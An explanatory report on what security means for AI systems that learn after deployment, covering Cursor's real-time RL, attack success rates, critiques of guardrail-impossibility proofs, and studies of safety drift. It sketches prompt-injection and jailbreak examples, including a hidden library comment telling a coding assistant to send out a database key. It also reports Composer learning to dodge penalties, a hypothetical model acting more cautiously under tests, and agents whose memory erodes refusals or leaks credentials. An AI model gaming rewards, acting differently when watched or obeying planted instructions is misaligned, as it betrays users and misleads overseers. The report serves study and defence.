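# What "secure" means for an AI system that keeps learning after deployment

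## What changes in an AI system after it is deployed?

Computer security means keeping a system from doing what its owner has forbidden, even when someone is trying to make it do so. When a researcher finds a flaw in ordinary software, a public catalogue typically gives it a number and lists the affected versions, the maker writes a patch, and users install it. For example, Heartbleed, a 2014 bug in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, let strangers read pieces of a server's memory because a length check was missing. The catalogue entry listed versions 1.0.1 through 1.0.1f as affected, and version 1.0.1g fixed the bug. An administrator could look up a version number to tell whether a copy of OpenSSL had the flaw, because the code in a given version stays the same after it is installed.

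Machine learning systems fit this routine badly. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by calculating with billions of numbers called weights. These are set by training, not written by a programmer, so there is often no faulty line of code to correct. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, points out that testers cannot try every condition and usually have no formal theory to rely on. It adds that some AI systems keep changing after deployment, through periodic retraining on new data or through learning while they run. In this report, a learning system is a deployed AI system whose later behaviour depends on what it encountered in use, and a version is its state between two updates.

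### The basic attacks

Whether a system is secure depends on who is attacking it. Security engineers therefore write a threat model, which describes what an attacker can see and change, what resources the attacker has, and what would count as a successful attack. In a threat model for a bank card, the thief might have the card but not the PIN, get three tries at a cash machine, and succeed if money comes out.

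Prompt injection works because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page that contains a line, in white text on a white background, telling the assistant to forward the user's latest email. If the assistant forwards the email, the injection has succeeded. In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the user. For example, a chatbot refuses to give someone a recipe for a poison, but provides it when they ask for a scene in a novel in which a chemist explains the recipe.

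In a poisoning attack, an attacker places chosen data where the system will learn from it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* gives the example of a chatbot that changes its weights after every piece of user feedback, which malicious users could easily train to be racist. The effects of a poisoning attack outlast the conversation in which it happened and reach people who never interacted with the attacker. The attack doesn't have to change the weights. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of several hundred papers, cites a test named AgentPoison, which measures whether one fabricated entry in an assistant's memory can shape its later plans.

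Researchers compare defences by their attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a stated test that produce the forbidden outcome. If testers plant 200 malicious web pages to make an assistant forward an email, and it does so six times, the rate is 3 per cent. That rate applies only to those pages and that version of the assistant. Cleverer pages may well produce a higher one, and an attacker who can try a hundred times needs to succeed only once. Chen and colleagues add that such scores "cannot distinguish a stopped event from a repaired cause". For example, if a filter blocks a malicious memory entry once, the block counts as a success for the defence even though the entry stays in memory.

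### The frozen model and the one that keeps learning

Most AI products go through four steps in order, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) sums up as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The developer trains a model on a large body of text and code, fixes its weights, tests it and puts it into service. Telling the model in a chat that it did a good job does not change its weights. Developers may collect such reactions and train a successor on them, but they do this training away from users, and testers can examine the successor before it ships.

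In the other life cycle, training continues after deployment. The Oxford post describes a hypothetical assistant named CodeBot whose weights change whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. By month six, its weights differ from those of month one and from those the evaluators tested. Continued learning is useful because an assistant frozen after training in January would lack information about a code library released in March, and would repeat mistakes its user had corrected many times. The drawback is what researchers call catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. A model's trained refusals are stored in the same weights as its other skills, so new learning can overwrite them too.

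### Four routes of change

An operator can also leave the weights alone and still end up with a system that behaves differently. Four routes lead there.

Retraining changes the weights. Some procedure, the update rule, takes the current version and new data and turns them into the next version.

An AI system can accumulate memory without any training. Transformer explains that Claude, for example, stores information from past chats in a separate database and uses it much as it would use an attached file. This adds to the text the model processes before answering but doesn't change the model itself.

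Operators also revise the parts around the model: its standing instructions, the tools it may use, and its guardrails (the filters, rules and trained refusals meant to stop forbidden inputs, outputs or actions). Some of this revision is now partly automatic. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes systems that analyse records of their own use, rewrite their instructions and test the proposed changes, with a person approving the result.

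The oldest way to change a deployed AI system, and the closest to how ordinary software is updated, is to replace it with a new release. GitHub improves the model behind its Copilot editing suggestions this way, training many candidates and evaluating them before a release. A new release may not draw on anything its predecessor encountered in use, and in that case the change is not learning.

Chen and colleagues put the first three routes into one notation. They write the state of an AI agent (a model that acts through tools as well as answering) at step t as

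Aₜ = (Θₜ, Mₜ, Tₜ, Wₜ)

where Θ stands for the weights and other model-side parameters, M for memory and context, T for tools and stored skills, and W for workflows and the routing of work between agents. The agent carries out a task and receives feedback. A proposal step turns the record and the feedback into candidate changes, and a selection step picks one of them, δ, or picks none. The update rule U then produces the next state:

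Aₜ₊₁ = U(Aₜ, δ)

Selecting a change depends on an estimate of how useful it is and a condition for whether the system has authority to make it. Chen and colleagues insist on keeping these separate. If a change helped with one task, that is evidence that it is useful, but it does not authorize the system to apply the change everywhere.

### Does memory count as learning?

Researchers disagree about whether the second route counts as learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative excludes it. When ChatGPT recalls a user's name, for example, it looks the name up without changing its weights. The argument for excluding it is that changes to the weights are harder to repair. Someone can delete a harmful document that an assistant retrieves, but removing a harmful pattern that training has written into the weights requires finding and altering the right parameters among billions, and nobody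 knows how to do that reliably.

Chen and colleagues' definition covers any reusable state that the agent updates from its own experience, whether weights, memory entries, tool definitions, skills or workflows. It includes a system that writes to its document collection and later acts on what it wrote, but a system that only looks things up in a fixed collection is outside the core of their subject. Usage in the field at least partly matches theirs, since *Learning on the Job* (2026) applies the term "continual learning" to agents with frozen weights.

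This disagreement is partly about terminology. The broader definition is more useful for security, since an attacker who wants a system to misbehave next week does not care where the cause is stored. The Oxford point about repair still holds, but the difference is one of degree and smaller than it first appears. An agent may read a malicious sentence, save it as a note, summarise the note into a rule and build the rule into a routine that runs with access to tools. Deleting the original note then leaves the rule and the routine in place, and Chen and colleagues found little research on cleaning up such derived material. Memory is easier to inspect and reverse than weights, but only while someone can still trace which rules and routines came from which notes.

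### A new checkpoint every five hours

The clearest public case of weights that change through use comes from Cursor, which makes programming tools. Cursor started with Tab, a model that predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit. C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) dates the new version of Tab to September 2025. Cursor used reinforcement learning, which gives each action a numerical reward and shifts the weights towards actions that earn more.

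Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate it with a simplified reward: 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25 per cent. A model that maximises this reward learns to keep quiet below that threshold, though nobody has programmed the threshold into it. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a checkpoint (a saved set of weights) and collect the data for the next step. The haste has a mathematical reason. The calculation works properly only on data that the current version produced, so after each change the company has to put the new version in front of users again. The resulting model made 21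 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28 per cent higher.

Cursor then applied the approach to Composer, a larger model that edits whole files and runs commands. *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL* dates the announcement to late March 2026. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the training loop in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Software on the user's machine records reactions, such as whether an edit stays in the code or the user sends an annoyed follow-up. Cursor gathers billions of tokens (fragments of text) from interactions with the current checkpoint, converts them into rewards, and uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights. The team then evaluates the updated model and deploys it if the results are good. The loop takes about five hours, so Cursor can ship several checkpoints in a day.

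The team learns from real people because users are harder to simulate than computers. The gains it reports for Composer 1.5 are modest. In a comparison between groups of users, edits persisted in the code 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13 per cent, and responses came 10.3 per cent faster.

The release check, the step that most needs scrutiny for security, is meant to catch significant regressions. Jackson and colleagues name only one test, CursorBench, which the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as a benchmark of real-world software engineering. They mention no test of resistance to attack, though Cursor may well run one. The process also didn't catch everything, since Composer twice learned to dodge penalties before the team corrected the reward.

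Composer has features of both life cycles. Each checkpoint is evaluated before release and frozen while people use it, which would not be possible with CodeBot's constantly changing weights. But new versions can appear as often as every five hours, or up to 144 times in 30 days, and users' reactions to one version shape the next. Cursor has also continued to release named successors, such as Composer 2.5, which was built on the same open-source model as Composer 2. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 30 November that the product had been renamed Grok Build. The five-hour figure dates from before that change.

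### How common this is

Products like Composer remain exceptions. According to S&P Global, most deployed generative AI systems do not update their weights in use. Chen and colleagues still described deployed language models as largely static in October 2026. When Tab's new version appeared, RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) called it the first successful case of using this kind of training to improve a live service.

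There is thinner evidence that a few others have followed. According to Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026), the German firm MVTec has added a continual-learning feature to its industrial image-recognition software so that it can adapt when a production line changes. AI CERTs reports that customers of Trajectory, an 11-person start-up, update their models weekly. AIgazine describes a weekly cycle of deploying, collecting, learning and validating for xAI's Grok 4.20, which could equally mean retraining the weights or revising the instructions.

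Research is moving faster than products. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) reported in March, the month of Cursor's announcement, that effective methods for learning directly from users were still lacking. It proposed comparing the model's reply with the reply it would have given had it already seen the user's next message. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a loop much like Composer's, in which each updated model goes back to users to gather the next round of experience. In November, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) went further by having the model itself produce the update. A model with 27 billion weights diagnosed its own failures, edited the weights responsible without conventional training, and did significantly better on problems it had never seen.

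Gradient Flow guesses that routine weight updates will be adopted first where use is heavy, the work is valuable and feedback is clear, as in programming. Learning through memory and revised instructions is cheaper and easier to undo than updating weights, and is already spreading among teams that may never think of it as learning.

### A coding assistant with a secret to keep

A developer runs a hypothetical assistant, updated as often as Composer, on a private project in which one file holds the access key to a customer database. The attacker has no access to the developer's machine but maintains a small open-source library that the project uses. The attacker hides a comment in the library's documentation with instructions for any AI assistant to send the contents of the key file to an outside address. The forbidden outcome is that the key leaves the machine. The attacker can also open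 an ordinary account with the assistant, so some of the user reactions that shape the next checkpoint may come from the attacker.

All four routes of change can affect the security of this key. If users have rewarded the assistant for following setup instructions in documentation, a retrained checkpoint may be more likely to follow the hidden comment. A stored note that "this project uploads its configuration at setup" could let the attack continue in a session where nobody opens the library. An operator might loosen a filter on outgoing traffic because it kept blocking legitimate uploads. A new release might include a model that handles hidden comments differently.

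Suppose that at nine on Monday morning the provider tries 1,000 variants of the hidden comment on the current checkpoint, and the key never leaves the machine. By nine on Friday, there may have been 19 newer checkpoints that this test didn't cover.

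## Why does a verdict of "secure" or "vulnerable" fail for such a system?

After Monday's test, in which 1,000 hidden comments failed to extract the key, the provider might call the coding assistant secure. That verdict is doubtful for four reasons. The assistant's outputs are partly random, so an attack that failed once may work on another try. Nobody can test every input. The result applies to Monday's checkpoint, but the product will use later ones. Finally, a flaw in learned behaviour can't be fixed by patching a line of code, so it may come back after a repair.

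Of these problems, only two depend on learning, namely that test results go out of date and that repaired flaws can return. Random outputs, endless possible inputs and flaws that can't be traced to a particular line of code are equally a problem for a model whose weights never change.

### An attack that fails nine times and then works

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and usually draws one at random. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) write the output as G(u, r), where u is the prompt and r is the seed, which fixes the random choices. Changing only the seed can turn a refusal into compliance.

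Suppose one of the hidden comments makes the assistant leak the key one time in ten. A test that tries each comment once has a 90 per cent chance of missing it. An attacker who plants that comment in a popular library gets a fresh draw whenever somebody's assistant reads it, and after n draws the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

which comes to 65 per cent after 10 draws and 99 per cent after 44.

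If one seed that produces the leak were enough to call the assistant vulnerable, nearly every language model would be vulnerable to nearly everything, because the calculation gives every token some probability unless the operator cuts off the unlikely ones. The operator can also remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token. The attacker then has to vary the wording instead of retrying the same prompt, but this takes little effort.

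A system with some randomness in its behavior can still be called secure if attacks succeed rarely enough. A thief with three tries at a four-digit PIN has a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing it, and banks treat that as good enough. But because of the randomness, testers have to repeat each attack and report how often it succeeds.

### Nobody can try every input

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of 20 tokens, too many to test them all. Engineers can prove some programs correct without testing every input. For example, a routine that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, but they can prove it correct by reasoning from its code. Testers usually have no theory that would let them do this for a language model, so they try a sample of prompts and hope that the model behaves similarly on the rest.

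Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argued that one successful attack proves a system is insecure, but no observation proves it is secure, because a clean record may only mean that the attack hasn't happened yet. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that does not refute the claim that somebody will guess it.

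No observation can show that a system is secure. This makes it impossible to refute the claim that a system needs a certain filter to be secure, because doing so would require identifying a secure system without the filter. New evidence can therefore justify adding a defence but never removing one.

Replacing "secure" with "more secure" doesn't help much either. If users with and without the filter fare equally well, its supporters can say that nobody has tried the relevant attack yet, or that the attack is rare. Herley estimates that for an attack that hits one user in a million each year, detecting a significant difference would take millions of users and several years.

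Herley's first formal claim makes an exception with the words "Unless an interval is specified". Nothing can refute the claim that somebody will eventually guess the password, but if the claim is that somebody will guess it this year, it is refuted when the year ends and nobody has. Similarly, a provider can't show that the database key will never leave the machine, but can find out whether it left during a given 30 days, provided somebody would notice. Herley assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it occurs, but a copied key may leave no trace.

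### Vassilev's theorem

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), published in the May issue of *IEEE Security & Privacy*, makes the stronger claim that mathematics proves that for any set of guardrails, however good, some prompt will defeat it. Apostol Vassilev is a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In a June press release, NIST said one implication of the proof is that there will always be a way to make an AI system disregard its rules. The trade press repeated this, for instance in Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026).

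The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. Chaitin's version concerns the shortest program that outputs a given string. A string of a million zeros has a very short one, "print 0 a million times", but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself. Chaitin showed that every fixed, reliable proof system has a length limit beyond which it can't prove that any particular string's shortest program is longer than the limit, even though this is true of all but finitely many strings.

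The preprint, Vassilev (2025), applies this to prompts as follows.

1. A policy blocks certain prompts. Call the set of blocked prompts Γ. It is infinite, because anyone can make a blocked prompt longer by putting a harmless sentence in front of it.
2. A checker C receives a statement T and a proposed proof, and returns 1 if the proof is valid. Vassilev uses "checker" as the general name for guardrails.
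3. Take a prompt x from Γ and a number n. Let T be the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n".
4. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since Γ is infinite, T is true for infinitely many prompts.
5. Now write a search program. It works through the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs, in order of length, and outputs the first x for which C accepts a proof of T.
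6. The text of this program is the same for every n, except for the number n itself, which takes about log₂ n bits to write. The program's length is therefore c + log₂ n for some constant c, which is less than n once n is large.
7. If the search ever output a prompt x, a program shorter than n would have produced x, and T would be false even though C had accepted a proof of it. So the search never succeeds. T is true for infinitely many prompts, and C cannot confirm it for any of them.

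Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

### What the proof establishes

The seven steps are essentially Chaitin's argument, and they hold for a reliable checker, but the conclusion about evasion doesn't follow from them. The statement that C can't confirm is about program length, and a guardrail can refuse a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Earlier in the preprint, Vassilev gives a more relevant example of something to verify, that x is an adversarial prompt the policy deems unacceptable, but the proof uses the statement about length instead. The proof also takes every x from Γ, which contains the prompts that the policy already blocks.

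The theorem holds even for a filter that refuses every prompt, so it can't imply that every filter can be evaded. For that filter, Γ contains all prompts and every step of the proof is valid. There are still infinitely many truths about program length that the checker can't confirm, but no prompt gets past the filter.

If we read Γ more generously as the prompts that the policy ought to block, the search program would need a way to list exactly those prompts, which assumes much of what is in doubt. T would also still be about length.

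Vassilev offers a second theorem for real assistants, which limit the length of a prompt, but its proof has further problems. The proof allows for the case in which programs of length n or less can output every blocked prompt. T is then false for every blocked prompt, and the checker is right not to confirm it. Vassilev still counts this case as satisfying the theorem, which requires a true statement that cannot be proved.

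Vassilev treats the value of the constant c as out of scope, but it also matters once prompts are finite. The search program has to contain the checker. If the checker is a guardrail with a billion 16-bit weights, it takes about 16 billion bits, so step 6 works only for n above 16 billion. At Vassilev's average of four characters per token, a prompt of a million tokens is about 32 million bits long, and a program that simply prints it is barely longer. T is therefore false for every prompt up to that length when n is above 16 billion. The argument can still work for a small checker made of handwritten rules, but even then it concerns only program length.

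The published article's abstract makes the same claims about limits as the preprint's, but it no longer mentions extending Gödel's theorem to AI or providing practical approaches. However, NIST's press release featured Gödel and a programme of constant testing and repair.

Nobody appears to have published a rebuttal. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, credits Vassilev as the inspiration and proves a tidier theorem. For large enough n, a fixed, reliable proof system cannot prove, for any instance x, both that x complies with a policy and that no program of length n or less produces x. This is correct, but it follows from the condition on length alone, whatever the policy is. Hasan then infers that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant instance above a certain complexity. A policy that every reply must begin with the word "Draft" is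 a counterexample, because a verifier can confirm compliance by reading the first five letters, however complex the rest of the reply is.

Amer and colleagues prove something closer to the popular claim. Their guard either blocks or passes each output, and it is exact if it blocks everything forbidden and passes everything permitted. For a model that can produce any finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always correctly determine whether a text violates it. A list of banned phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would do something harmful when run is not. For any program, we can build a second one that runs the first and does the harmful thing only if the first finishes. An algorithm that could always tell whether the second program is harmful could therefore tell whether the first ever finishes, and Alan Turing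 showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for all programs.

For such a policy, a guard that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones. This limit applies only if outputs can be arbitrarily long. If they have a maximum length, an exact guard exists in principle, since a long enough table could list every forbidden text. The theorem also doesn't set a minimum on how often a guard errs in practice.

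A guard with a low average error can still allow large losses when some users are hostile. Amer and colleagues let α be the share of uses that come from an attacker, σ the attacker's chance of getting a forbidden output past the guard, and λ the smallest loss from such an output. The expected loss per use is then at least ασλ. If one use in 10,000 is hostile, half of those attacks succeed, and each success costs $1 million, the expected loss is at least $50 per use, however well the guard handles everyone else.

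It is still a good working assumption that some prompt will get through a current system's defences, but the support for it is experimental. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which about 3 per cent of 1.8 million attacks on AI agents succeeded, but nearly every agent broke its rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Those results are weak evidence about a future system with different defences.

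### A test result expires when the system updates

A learning system's good test result can go out of date even if no one attacks the system. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how this might happen to its hypothetical CodeBot. When CodeBot refuses requests, users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are. If updates are based on user satisfaction, the model learns that people who object usually have honest reasons, and it refuses less often. It might also learn how to exploit software flaws from researchers who discuss them legitimately. Or it might learn to recognise the style of a formal test and be more cautious there than elsewhere. Constant testing doesn't fully solve this, because the model may learn from the tests too.

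A product like Composer freezes each checkpoint while people use it, so the finding that Monday's checkpoint leaked nothing in 1,000 attempts remains true of that checkpoint but stops describing the product once a newer one replaces it. By the time a two-day security evaluation finishes, the provider could be nine checkpoints ahead. Stored memory can also make a verdict wrong for some users, because two developers on the same checkpoint, with different notes saved from past sessions, may get different behaviour from the same hidden comment.

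Learning also weakens the firmer half of Herley's asymmetry, that a successful attack proves a system vulnerable. For a fixed product, that proof holds as long as the product exists. But an attack that worked on a learning system's Monday checkpoint may fail on Friday's, so a verdict of "vulnerable" can expire too.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) tries to turn this argument into a theorem. It represents self-modification as a rule that turns one program into the next. It concludes from Rice's theorem (1953) that no algorithm can tell from a program's current safety certification whether the next version will be safe. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can correctly answer, for every program, any non-trivial question about what the program computes.

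That rules out a single method that works for all programs. A provider needs an answer about only one assistant and one update rule, which may be much easier to get. Amer and colleagues point out that engineers have proved properties of a particular operating-system kernel, even though no algorithm can decide the correctness of every program. The provider can also wait for the new version and test it before release. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped evolving, but also discusses ways to contain a changing system, such as requiring a proof with each update, that give up some generality, speed or exactness. Guarantees enforced outside the model, such as a block on outgoing traffic, don't depend on predicting its next version.

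How long a verdict stays useful depends on how much the system's behaviour changes between checkpoints, which has to be measured. If behaviour barely changes, a test result from Monday is still a good guide on Friday, but a single update that undoes a trained refusal could make the result useless the same day.

### A flaw with no line to patch

The catalogue that listed Heartbleed is called CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. In *AI security is the new zero-day, and we're not ready*, security practitioner Richard Beck argues that CVE doesn't suit AI because its process is designed for flaws in static code, which someone can identify and patch. A flaw in an AI system may instead be an unexpected shift in behaviour or a blind spot in the training data. According to Beck, many vendors dismiss reports of such flaws because they don't fit the traditional definition, and flaws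 without a CVE number often go ignored. Beck blames a "binary view" in which systems are either vulnerable or not.

A catalogue entry for the coding assistant would be hard to make useful. The list of affected versions would have to include every checkpoint on which the hidden comment sometimes works, which would require testing each one. The fixed version might be a checkpoint on which the comment works less often. Users couldn't do much with the entry, since the provider runs the model and decides when to replace it. An entry could still describe the attack and warn other companies, so this is a stronger objection to listing version numbers than to having a catalogue.

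Beck also gives a reason to limit this complaint. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit, lists the ten main vulnerabilities of language-model applications. Beck says that attackers can exploit seven of them only through a security flaw in an API, the ordinary software interface through which other programs reach the model. Programmers can patch flaws of this kind, such as an access key left in the code, by changing specific lines.

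For the others, repair usually means a new filter or more training. Suppose the provider trains the assistant to ignore the kind of hidden comment that worked, and the comments then fail in a retest. The retest doesn't show whether the model has stopped obeying instructions in documentation or has only learned to spot those particular comments. A frozen model has this problem too, but whatever the repair achieved there will last as long as the weights and filters stay the same.

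A repair to a learning system may not last, because a later update meant to improve code suggestions can overwrite it. The provider therefore has to check for retention, which means that an attack once blocked stays blocked after later updates.

Old bugs return in ordinary software too, for example when a programmer restores an earlier copy of a file, but the programmer can compare the two versions and find the line that changed. After an update that adjusts all of a model's weights, the same comparison yields billions of small differences that nobody can interpret. The practical way to check whether an old flaw has returned is to rerun the attack that exploited it.

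### The case for keeping a yes-or-no answer

People still have to make yes-or-no decisions about such a system. Cursor has to decide whether to deploy a checkpoint, and a company has to decide whether to give the assistant access to its customer database. If testers measure an attack success rate of 0.4 per cent, someone has to judge whether that is low enough.

Cryptographers have long treated security as a matter of degree. Any encryption key can be guessed with enough luck. An attacker who makes a trillion guesses a second for a hundred years has about one chance in 10¹⁷ of finding a random 128-bit key, and cryptographers call that secure. The same attacker would find a 40-bit key in about a second. Security rises steadily between those two lengths, and standards bodies choose the minimum length that counts as secure.

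A verdict of "secure" in cryptography is also conditional. Herley's example is Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret over an open line. Its security proof assumes that a certain mathematical problem is too hard to compute. A successful attack would show that this assumption was wrong, so the claim can be refuted in a way that a bare "secure" can't.

A pass mark is harder to justify for a language model than for an encryption method. Each extra bit in an encryption key doubles the number of possible keys, so a designer can calculate how much safety it adds against guessing. Nobody has a comparable formula for how much better an attacker with ten times the budget would do against the coding assistant. The assistant also changes as people use it, while an encryption method does not.

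A verdict of "secure" can also be true by definition without predicting harm. Herley notes that if security means resistance to guessing, a longer password is more secure by definition, but its owner won't necessarily suffer fewer break-ins. Similarly, if "secure" means that the assistant passed a test with 1,000 hidden comments, a customer can use the verdict to judge the risk of stolen keys only to the extent that real attacks resemble those comments.

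Amer and colleagues recommend that a rule about the meaning or effect of outputs specify a pattern of use, an adversary, and the error rate tolerated under those conditions. A provider can then answer yes or no when asked whether the system meets the rule. If the system keeps learning, the provider also has to name the version the answer covers and state how long that version will be in use.

Approving a checkpoint for five hours commits the provider to less than approving a model for a year, but the provider has to do it far more often. Suppose each release has a 1 per cent chance of letting a leaky checkpoint through, independently of the others. A five-hour cycle allows up to 144 releases in 30 days. Over that many releases, the chance that at least one leaky checkpoint gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁴⁴, or about 76 per cent.

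## How much does security shift when a system learns in use?

The 1 per cent chance of releasing a leaky checkpoint was only an illustration. Researchers typically measure how much an AI agent's behaviour changes as it learns by giving it harmful requests, letting it learn from ordinary work, and then repeating the requests. Most of the agents carried out more of the requests the second time, even when everything they had learned from was harmless. Some shifted by only 2 percentage points, while others stopped refusing most of the requests they had refused before.

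### Seven agents with fixed weights

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that learn only through memory, while their weights stay fixed. The tests used seven language models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. After a task, the agent software condensed the record into short notes, such as advice to locate an object before trying to use it. For each new task, it added the three most relevant notes to the prompt.

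The team tested two kinds of memory. In the offline version, the notes came from 812 earlier tasks on simulated websites and 269 in a simulated home, and they did not change during testing. In the online version, the agent kept adding notes as it worked. In both versions, every task that produced a note was harmless.

The agents then went through three sets of test cases. BrowserART has 100 harmful web browser tasks, such as setting up a fake identity. The web part of Agent-SafetyBench has 657 cases, and SafeAgentBench has 269 hazardous household instructions. GPT-4o judged the results. The table lists the percentage of cases with an unsafe outcome before and after offline learning.

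| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench (web) | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 → 50 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 → 23 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 → 61 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 → 53 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62 → 76 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62 → 73 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
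| Qwen3-8B | 65 → 77 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

All 21 rates went up, by between 1.8 and 14 percentage points.

### Could the differences be chance?

Some of these rises could be due to chance. Claude's rise on BrowserART, from 17 to 23, is a difference of six requests out of 100. If its true rate had not changed, two separate samples of 100 requests would still differ by at least that much about 29 per cent of the time. On the same assumption, a difference at least as large as GPT-4o's 13-point rise would occur about 6 per cent of the time. Several of the small rises on Agent-SafetyBench could also be due to chance, even though it has 657 cases.

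This calculation is rough because it doesn't account for the agents facing the same 100 requests both times. A better one counts the requests that changed from safe to unsafe or back. In the online runs, Claude's unsafe requests rose from 17 to 22. Zhao and colleagues sorted the requests that turned unsafe by cause, and their percentages for Claude are consistent with 11 such requests. Since the net rise was five, about six must have turned safe. In 17 coin tosses, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 6 occurs a third of the time. For GPT-4o the split was about 20 to 6, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in a hundred times.

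The agreement across models is stronger evidence than any single row. If learning made no difference, rises and falls would be equally likely, and the chance of seeing 21 rises out of 21 would be about one in two million. The real odds are less extreme because four of the seven models belong to one family and all seven faced the same requests. Still, luck is unlikely to explain the direction of the change, though the size of the change for any one model is much less certain.

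### Why harmless notes weaken refusals

In the online runs, Zhao and colleagues repeated the safety tests after every 20 learning steps in the simulated home and every 10 on the web. The unsafe rate rose sharply at first and then stayed high, and no model returned to its starting level. In a longer run of more than 800 steps, Qwen3-32B's unsafe rate on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52 per cent to just over 55 per cent. A safety test before the agents' first task would therefore have missed most of the change, but one after the early rise would have caught much of it.

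Notes also make the prompt longer, and long prompts can make a model behave worse. To check this, the team removed the notes and padded the standing instructions to the same length. With padding, GPT-4o carried out 38 of the 100 harmful tasks in BrowserART, compared with 37 before learning and 51 with notes. Across the five models tested this way, padding raised the rate of harmful tasks carried out by 0 to 3 points and notes raised it by 5 to 16, so the content of the notes matters, not just their length.

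Three paid annotators then read the cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In one household case, the agent was told to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. It retrieved notes about activating key components, locating objects and breaking a task into steps, and used them to plan the job. None of these notes is wrong, but they are all about how to get a task done. Notes from harmless work rarely include a reason to stop. The agents became even less safe when they retrieved more of these notes at a time.

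Part of the rise came instead from agents that had failed at a harmful task only because they formatted their output wrongly, which the notes fixed. These fixes explained at most 17 per cent of the changed cases on BrowserART for any model, but 39 per cent of Claude's in the household test. In those cases the agent became more competent, and its earlier score had overstated its caution.

An obvious remedy is to let the agent remember refusals too. Zhao and colleagues added 50 harmful tasks to the online learning and controlled by hand which records the agents kept. Records of refusals limited the rise in unsafe outcomes, even when the memory also contained records of harmful tasks the agent had carried out. But agents with refusals in memory also completed fewer harmless tasks, a problem known as over-refusal.

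Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a larger shift in a single agent. They call unintended harmful changes from an agent's own learning "misevolution". Their coding agent, built on a Qwen3 model with 480 billion weights, spent three rounds distilling strategies from ordinary programming problems. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests then fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent. The attack success rate rose less, from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent, because many of the requests it no longer refused still didn't count as successful attacks. Telling the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself raised the refusal rate to only 66.9 per cent.

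### Harmful requests and hidden instructions

Zhao and colleagues call their measure an attack success rate, but it mostly measures how often an agent does something harmful when asked. The hypothetical coding assistant with a database key to protect faces a different threat, in which its user asks for something harmless and a stranger tries to redirect it with a hidden comment. An agent that has become readier to act may plausibly also be readier to follow such a comment, but these results don't establish that.

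*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studies a situation closer to the case of the key, though without an attacker. Some of the tests used agents like OpenClaw, which run on a user's computer with access to its files and passwords. The researchers put unique marker strings in the credential files and counted a violation whenever a marker appeared in the agent's reply, in a file it wrote or in its record of tool use. Violations became more frequent as routine work filled the agent's memory.

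Suppose a user asks an agent for a script that checks whether a service is running, and the agent saves a note on how to run it. When the user asks for the check again in a later session, the agent can expose credentials by following its own note.

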